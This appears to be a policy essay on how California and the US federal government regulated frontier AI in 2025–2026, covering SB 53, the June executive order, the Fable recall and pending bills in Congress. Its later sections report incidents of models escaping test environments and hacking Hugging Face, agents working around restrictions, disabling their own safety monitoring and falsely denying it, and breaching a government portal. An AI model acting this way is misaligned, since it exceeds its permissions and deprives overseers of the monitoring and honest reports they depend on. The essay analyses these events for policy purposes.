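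SB 53 became weaker on its way through the legislature. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes this to lobbying by technology companies. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that result in harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company that the bill counts as large.

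Advocates of stricter rules mostly object that nobody checks whether companies comply. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Illinois audit partly answers this objection, but the company hires the auditor, so the conflict of interest that Peltzman described in drug testing could arise here too. In 2026 California passed AB 1405, which will register AI auditors and set standards for their independence.

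Some opponents of regulation object even to laws this mild. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, lists the RAISE Act among the ten worst state policies on AI. Others are more favourable. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey compares the three laws and concludes that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. One draft federal bill also closely follows the state laws.

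### The first year of SB 53

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of these incidents triggered SB 53's disclosure rules, and that OpenAI itself revealed the hack.

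SB 53's narrowed definition of an incident explains why. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. The law was supposed to give the state early warning of catastrophes, but it doesn't require developers to report a loss of control that harms no one. SB 1047 would probably have required a report within 72 hours, because it covered models acting on their own in ways that raised the risk of critical harm. According to the Pho article, Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

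In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to extend SB 53 to models still being trained or evaluated before release. It wanted developers to monitor these models for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

The published frameworks proved more useful, because outsiders could compare OpenAI's conduct with its public commitments. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released new models without risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

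California sued OpenAI in November. The state alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also calls the company a public nuisance. Courts apply public nuisance, a centuries-old legal doctrine, after the event.

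The fullest review of the law's first year is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study by thirteen authors for the Carnegie Endowment. They find that risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed are now documented, since models have exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. They call the law a critical first step but think California still needs more capacity to evaluate models, better information about serious incidents and a response to AI that automates its own development. The study is not wholly independent, because one author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the expert group whose report inspired the law and now works at Anthropic.

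The number of incidents companies have reported to California is not yet public, because the state's first anonymised summaries are not due until 2027, according to ObjectSecurity's *CA SB 53*.

Eight days after the Carnegie study appeared, Newsom released recommendations for much stronger rules. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that the state set minimum safety standards and that independent testers check models throughout training, development and deployment. It would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and limit how AI is used to design its successors. The bill Newsom vetoed had also required a shutdown capability. The legislature has not yet turned the new proposals into law.

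### Whether rules should wait for evidence

The members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 held the common view that legislators should restrict AI only once they have good evidence of harm. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who also opposed the bill and later co-led Newsom's expert group, has argued that AI policy should rest on science rather than science fiction.

There are good reasons to wait before regulating. A rule has costs as soon as it applies, and one aimed at an imagined danger may miss the real one and be hard to change, as Europe found with genetically modified crops.

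In their reply, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell agree that evidence should guide policy but object to demanding strong evidence before passing any rule at all. AI companies hold much of the evidence about their models and can choose what to publish. If no law makes them disclose it, legislators see few signs of danger and conclude that they have no grounds for a law, so the evidence stays hidden. Some harms are also easier to study than others, so unprecedented ones are underrepresented in published research.

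To escape this circle, the three researchers distinguish rules that limit what companies may do from rules that produce information. Limits may need strong evidence. Duties to register models, let outsiders study them and report incidents need much less, because their purpose is to find out whether there is a problem.

The California experts reached a similar conclusion from three historical cases. Tobacco companies' own research linked smoking to cancer while they told the public that the question was open. Oil company scientists accurately forecast global warming decades ago, while their employers emphasised the uncertainty. The early internet's designers gave security a low priority, and adding it afterwards has been expensive. The experts also accepted modelling and simulation as evidence, so legislators would not have to wait until people were hurt before acting.

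Tobacco is a less encouraging precedent than it looks, however, because it shows that disclosure can remove ignorance as an obstacle to regulation while leaving an industry's political power intact. The US Surgeon General announced in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer, and Congress required warning labels the next year. But the industry was strong enough to keep Congress from giving the FDA power over tobacco products until 2009.

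AI companies have also been more open than tobacco companies were. Several regularly publish alarming findings about their own models, and the public learned of the Hugging Face hack from OpenAI. This openness weakens the analogy but doesn't defeat the argument, because outsiders can't tell what companies have left out, and a company may become less candid once its disclosures lead to lawsuits.

In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report*, written by about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act on thin evidence, they may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society unprepared. This dilemma resembles Collingridge's but emphasizes speed more, because a new model may suddenly have an ability that its predecessor lacked.

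One partial solution is to agree in advance what evidence will trigger which rule. For example, if tests show that a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, a law could bar the developer from releasing the model until outside testers have confirmed that its safeguards work. Legislators could agree on the rule while the danger was still hypothetical, and it would restrict nobody until the evidence appeared. The three state laws instead leave companies to set their own thresholds in their frameworks.

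### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should put resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, ahead of early restriction. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. That would give governments time to notice most problems and respond.

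Many defences work whichever model an attacker uses. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders, so someone with AI-written instructions for a pathogen still can't get the material. Software companies can use AI to find and fix flaws before criminals exploit them. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting who may build powerful models would be hard to enforce and would concentrate AI in a few companies. If the restrictions then failed, people who had relied on them would have no other protection. They do support transparency and incident reporting, which are useful however fast AI develops.

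Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputed this timetable in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), arguing that people were already adopting AI quickly, including in professions such as medicine where caution might be expected. The Hugging Face hack challenges the theory of slow adoption even more, because the models did the damage during testing, before any customer had adopted them.

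Institutions may also waste the time they have. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing transformative AI, argues that they often fail to take exponential growth seriously until it is too late to respond well. The International Energy Agency predicted for over a decade that the growth of solar power would level off, while the industry kept growing by about 25 per cent a year, or about ninefold in ten years. A few striking failures don't show how common such mistakes are, but they are a reason not to count on a timely response.

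Resilience and restriction can also support each other. If a developer holds back a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, other companies have time to repair their systems. Resilience is the better strategy for frequent harms that people can recover from, such as fraud. It is a much less reassuring strategy for a new contagious disease, which could spread worldwide before anyone had made enough vaccine. Grace's point about laboratory escapes applies here too, since the ability to recover helps little if the first failure is devastating.

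### Early regulation or preparation for it

SB 53 belongs at position 3 in the ordering above because it took effect after people were using frontier models but before any had caused the catastrophes it addresses. It is also early for each new model, since it applies no later than the day of release, but it mostly regulates information. A company that publishes an accurate account of a dangerous model has met its duty and may release the model.

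The closest precedent is the American drug law of 1906, which required producers to disclose the narcotics in a medicine but let them keep selling it. Congress began requiring evidence of safety before sale 32 years later, after a mass poisoning. California's governor proposed mandatory standards only fourteen months after SB 53 was signed, when no one had died. But the escapes of 2026 prompted the proposal, so it was still partly a response to visible harm.

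SB 53 deserves little credit for revealing those escapes, because companies disclosed them voluntarily. It has done more to prepare California to act. An office now receives reports, companies have written down commitments that a court can examine, and legislators have definitions they can amend, much as the European Union had a text to build on when ChatGPT appeared. California's legislators could start by requiring companies to report a model's escape even when nobody is hurt.

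## Pre-release review of AI models by the United States government in 2026

While the states were passing disclosure laws, the federal government had no law on frontier models, and President Trump had promised to keep it that way. Yet by the summer of 2026, without a vote in Congress, his officials were testing new models before release and, in at least one case, telling a company when it could release one.

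### From repeal to review

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order, a directive to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress. It required companies training the largest models to tell the government about the training and share the results of safety tests, but they didn't need permission to release the models. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

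Some voluntary testing continued under agreements that gave a Commerce Department agency access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Other leading developers had no such agreement, and the public had no right to see the results. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the administration spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI and dealt with the subject mainly by trying to override state safety laws.

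That changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In a few weeks of testing, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of software flaws unknown to the software's developers. Many were critical, and they included flaws in every major operating system. A criminal with the same model could have used them to break into computers. Anthropic therefore offered the model first to a small group of organisations, partly so that they could repair their systems.

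On May 19 the White House circulated a draft order asking developers to submit their most advanced models for government testing before release. Fortune (2026) reported a window of up to 90 days, while SiliconANGLE (2026) reported at least 90. Trump called off the signing on May 21, saying the order "could have been a blocker" (Insurance Journal, *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked*, 2026). Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had reportedly objected to the draft, while OpenAI supported it. On June 2 Trump signed a version with a shorter window.

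### The order of June 2

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a review system.

1. **Threshold.** Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
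2. **Designation.** A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on is covered.
3. **Early access.** The developer lets the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to "other trusted partners".
4. **Trusted partners.** The government and the developer together choose organisations that will get the model early, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

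Each step is voluntary, and this section of the order cannot be read as authorizing "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". On paper, the system is weaker than even the American drug law of 1938, which let officials stop a sale. The order doesn't mention what happens if the testers find something alarming.

The review period is at most 30 days, counted back from the day the first outside partners get the model. The public may have to wait longer for access. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so under the order's text, a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking could avoid review.

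The order also required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws by July 2. If several companies use powerful models to search the same operating system for flaws, its maintainers may receive thousands of overlapping reports, some of them wrong. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the searches, confirm which flaws are real and decide which ones need patches first. This could be the most useful part of the order, because attackers can't exploit a repaired flaw, whichever model they use. But the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested fiscal year 2027 funding for the clearinghouse.

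### Fable and GPT-5.6

The government intervened before the review system existed. By June, Anthropic had released Fable 5, which had the same underlying capabilities as its restricted model Mythos 5 but more safeguards. On June 12, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to order Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

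According to the risk consultancy RANE (2026), Amazon had reportedly given the administration a report on a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak was serious in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). As Anthropic understood it, the method was to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. Anthropic argued that no company could release a new model if one narrow jailbreak was enough to force a recall. The law firm Steptoe adds that in one case the model showed how a flaw could be exploited, which sounds more worrying. Outsiders can't determine how serious the jailbreak was, because the government never published its evidence and Anthropic had a commercial interest in defending its model.

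The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again in late June, and it lifted the remaining controls on June 30. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to give federal testers future frontier models before release. The Commerce Department's AI laboratory also tested a new safety filter for Fable, so the episode produced at least one extra safeguard, though nobody has shown how much it reduced the danger.

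The case also showed a weakness of testing before release. Anthropic had spent weeks before the launch working with the US government and others to attack Fable's safeguards, but the government still recalled the model over an attack method that came to light after the launch. More people try to break a model once it is public, much as rare side effects appear only when millions take a drug, so pre-release review needs to be paired with some power to act after release.

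OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 widely on June 26. At the government's request, it instead gave the model to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes this as a short-term step that should not become "the long-term default". On July 8 the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

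The delay was short, but it came when delays are expensive. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked in the Trump administration, points out that developers have only a few months to earn money from a new model before competitors catch up (quoted in Willison, 2026). If that period lasts three months, a twelve-day delay uses up about an eighth of it.

Some suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. But OpenAI was on better terms with the administration and received a similar request two weeks later, which suggests that hostility to Anthropic was not the whole explanation. Anthropic had received an order rather than a request, but Politico reported that the government had first asked it to withdraw Fable voluntarily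 and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. OpenAI therefore had reason to think that refusing a request could lead to an order.

### A response to a demonstration

The review system belongs at about position 2 in the ordering above, after the capability but before wide deployment. Officials began designing it when only selected organisations could use Mythos. The limits on GPT-5.6 also came before its wide release. The recall of Fable belongs at position 3, because Anthropic had already deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

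The administration was reacting to what Mythos could do, as the model had not caused a disaster. Governments had reacted in much the same way to prototypes of blinding lasers. In both cases, officials needed more concrete evidence than a forecast but did not wait for victims.

This is a strong counterexample to the claim that institutions cannot act before a technology is in wide use. The government disliked regulation, and the companies complied even though they wanted to release their products. The order came only about two months after the Mythos announcement. The executive branch could move that fast partly because it already had export-control powers, which the Commerce Department could apply to a model without waiting for Congress. American officials had similarly chosen in 1986 to regulate biotechnology under existing laws.

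The government acted early but was not prepared. Saif Khan, an adviser in the Biden administration, blamed the lack of preparatory work and expert staff on earlier dismissiveness about AI risks. He called the result "almost vibes-based" in comments to Politico that PYMNTS reports.

### Licensing without published rules

In early August, agencies reportedly finished the framework for reviewing models, but the White House decided not to publish it. It was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out that the public didn't know which models it covered or who had access to it. Officially, companies still took part voluntarily.

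When Trump signed the order, Ball argued that it would create an involuntary licensing system. After the limits on Fable and GPT-5.6, he wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody knew the requirements for a licence, including the administration, which did not seem to know what precautions would make it comfortable with the release of a model as capable as Mythos. Ball has since joined OpenAI, one of the companies under review, as he announced on The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

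The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reached nearly the same conclusion. It accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it worries that a president could misuse this power in secret. He could let his own party use a new model before an election while the other party waited, or hold back a company's model to help a competitor in which his family had invested. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions as long as the government discloses them and companies can challenge them in court.

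The legality of the present arrangement is also unclear. A writer at Just Security argued that the president could not create mandatory licensing without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly block any attempt. The June order to Anthropic did rest on a statute, and the government lifted it after 18 days. A request such as the one to OpenAI is even harder to challenge, because the company nominally agreed to it.

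Some secrecy is defensible. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and attackers would learn which weaknesses the agency cared about. But this is a better reason to hide the test questions than to hide the rules. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers at least know whether the government will review their model. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warns that officials can widen or narrow the reviews without telling anyone if the thresholds are classified.

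Safety groups made the opposite complaint. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and organisations including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the Senate that voluntary terms reach "only as far as tech companies will allow". They asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and checks before companies deploy models internally or publicly. They also wanted states to remain free to go further.

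Ball thought the system was compulsory in practice, while the safety groups thought it was too voluntary. Both have a point. A company that the government decides to stop has little choice but to cooperate. But the government has no duty to review any model or to stop a dangerous one, so the public can't rely on it to do either. A statute with published criteria could fix both problems by specifying what companies must do and when officials must act.

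### The accord of September 29

The White House responded to the pressure with another voluntary agreement. On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, but not Microsoft or Amazon.

*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the accord has four commitments, centred on independent audits and "robust internal controls". The commitments are "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce them in court. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

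The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House published a schedule. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what each company agreed to do:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
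| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check on compliance |

The first outside audits could therefore begin well before Illinois starts requiring them in 2028. But the companies have promised only to hire auditors by the end of the year, and no date is set for the auditors to finish. Each company also writes its own internal standards, so an auditor can check whether the company follows them but may have no basis for objecting if they are weak.

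Many laws grow out of voluntary promises, and Congress could build on the accord. Auditors will learn what access they need, and companies that have paid for audits will find it harder to call them impossible. The biologists' pause of 1974 led to compulsory rules within two years, but only because the NIH wrote them, and nobody has yet written such rules for the accord.

### The bills in Congress

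The first serious federal proposal of 2026 was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft with requirements for transparency, independent audits and security testing. Bullock considered its approach to frontier safety the best so far, but thought the bill would do more harm than good because it would override many state laws. On July 23, about seven weeks after the draft, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the draft's frontier-safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. That was quick for Congress. But although House committees had approved eleven AI bills over the summer, none had reached the floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

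*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals that existed by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Schiff (Democrat) | Trahan (Democrat) |
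| Main rule | Models must meet government safety standards | Developers need approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Testing before internal use | Yes | Approval applies to release | Not a stated requirement |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to drug approval. Hashim and colleagues see it as a formal version of what the administration was already doing. Formalizing the practice would be a large improvement for companies if the law specified what they had to show, and for the public if officials could no longer skip a review.

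The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, goes further. It would let the regulator limit how quickly frontier models' capabilities grow, or how much computing power and other resources go into developing them. It could also require "meaningful human oversight" of development, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. This is close to the emergency brake that Emborg proposed for Europe. Developers would also be liable for harm to third parties from actions they had not intended a model to take.

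The weak point of the SAFE AI Act is its timetable. The commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost at once, but most other measures would start 18 months after the law passed. If Trump signed it in June 2027, they would begin in December 2028. Developers could release several generations of models in that time. Some delay is reasonable, because the regulator would have to hire experts and write standards, and the EU ran into trouble by setting dates before its standards were ready. But testing could start before the standards become binding, since evaluators can learn a good deal about a model without an agreed pass mark.

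Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on October 16. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they are now. That would be hard to reconcile with the company's statement in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair statutory process. If a statute set a high bar for blocking a model and replaced the broad powers officials used against Fable, it would protect companies from arbitrary orders but also prevent some justified ones.

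The most restrictive proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026), it would outlaw AI that is far more capable than people, as well as systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. As its title suggests, the article argues that the precursor traits would cover systems people already use. The ban on superintelligence itself would be at position 1, before the capability exists, like Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research. But unlike an embryo's age, a model's closeness to superintelligence has no agreed measure. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

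None of these bills is law. Democrats will control Congress from January, which should help the stricter bills, but Trump could veto them. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor.

### Harm before release

Pre-release review works best for products that are harmless until they are sold. The incidents of 2026 showed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own using software and websites, can cause harm before release. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July were still in internal testing. Under the June order, the government's 30 days run up to the first release to outside partners, so the break-in could have happened before any review began.

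Anthropic had similar problems. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude models taking actions they were not supposed to take on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the effects minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

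OpenAI also reported two cases in which its agents weakened the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). The agents had taken routine instructions as permission, and one of them then falsely denied what it had done. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. The known damage was small, but the cases matter because a developer relies on monitoring to catch a dangerous model before release.

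Governments may also learn about an incident late. In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The direct effects were minor, but three months would be a very long delay if an agent had copied itself to other computers or stolen something important.

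The SAFE AI Act would partly close this gap by requiring tests before internal deployment. Deciding when internal deployment begins would be hard, because a developer tries many versions of a model during training, and its staff may start using one for real work within hours. Holding back each version for 30 days would be extremely expensive. Evaluators who already worked inside the company could test models during training, which is a good argument for the bill's design.

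Even an approval system would not have prevented the July hack, because the test itself went wrong. The closest precedent for regulating tests is the NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA, which set precautions for experiments. An equivalent rule for AI would require developers to test models with strong hacking skills on computers that have no route to the internet, and to use stricter isolation as models become more capable. Altman suggested something similar in 2015. Such a rule could start sooner than an approval system because it would not require agreement on whether a model was safe to release. But it would make some tests less realistic, since they couldn't show everything a model would do with internet access.

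### Downloadable and foreign models

The government could recall Fable because the model ran on computers Anthropic controlled, so Anthropic could stop answering customers' requests. The same order would have had much less effect on a model with published weights.

Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the secret framework does not restrict open models after release. An American developer can still submit an open model for review before release but does not have to. The case for submitting is stronger than for a model like Fable, because nobody can withdraw an open model later.

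Chinese developers have even less reason to take part. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the American government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that." The administration was still discussing separately whether to restrict the use of Chinese models in the United States. It could fairly easily stop federal agencies and contractors from using them, but foreign hackers would continue to.

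Castro objects that approval at home can't keep a capability from appearing abroad. This objection is weaker against the June order, which aims only to give defenders the model first. Suppose an American company develops a model that can find a serious flaw in hospital software, and a Chinese developer publishes an equally capable one six months later. If hospitals get early access to the first model, they have six months to repair the flaw, plus whatever time the review adds. If the American company instead releases its model to everyone on the first day, attackers can start looking for the flaw as soon as hospitals can.

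A short head start works only against vulnerabilities that people can fix in time. A software company can often write a patch in days, though a rural hospital may take months to install it. Nobody can make people immune to a new pathogen in 30 days. A head start would therefore achieve little for a model that could help design one, and the government would need the power to keep that model off the market.
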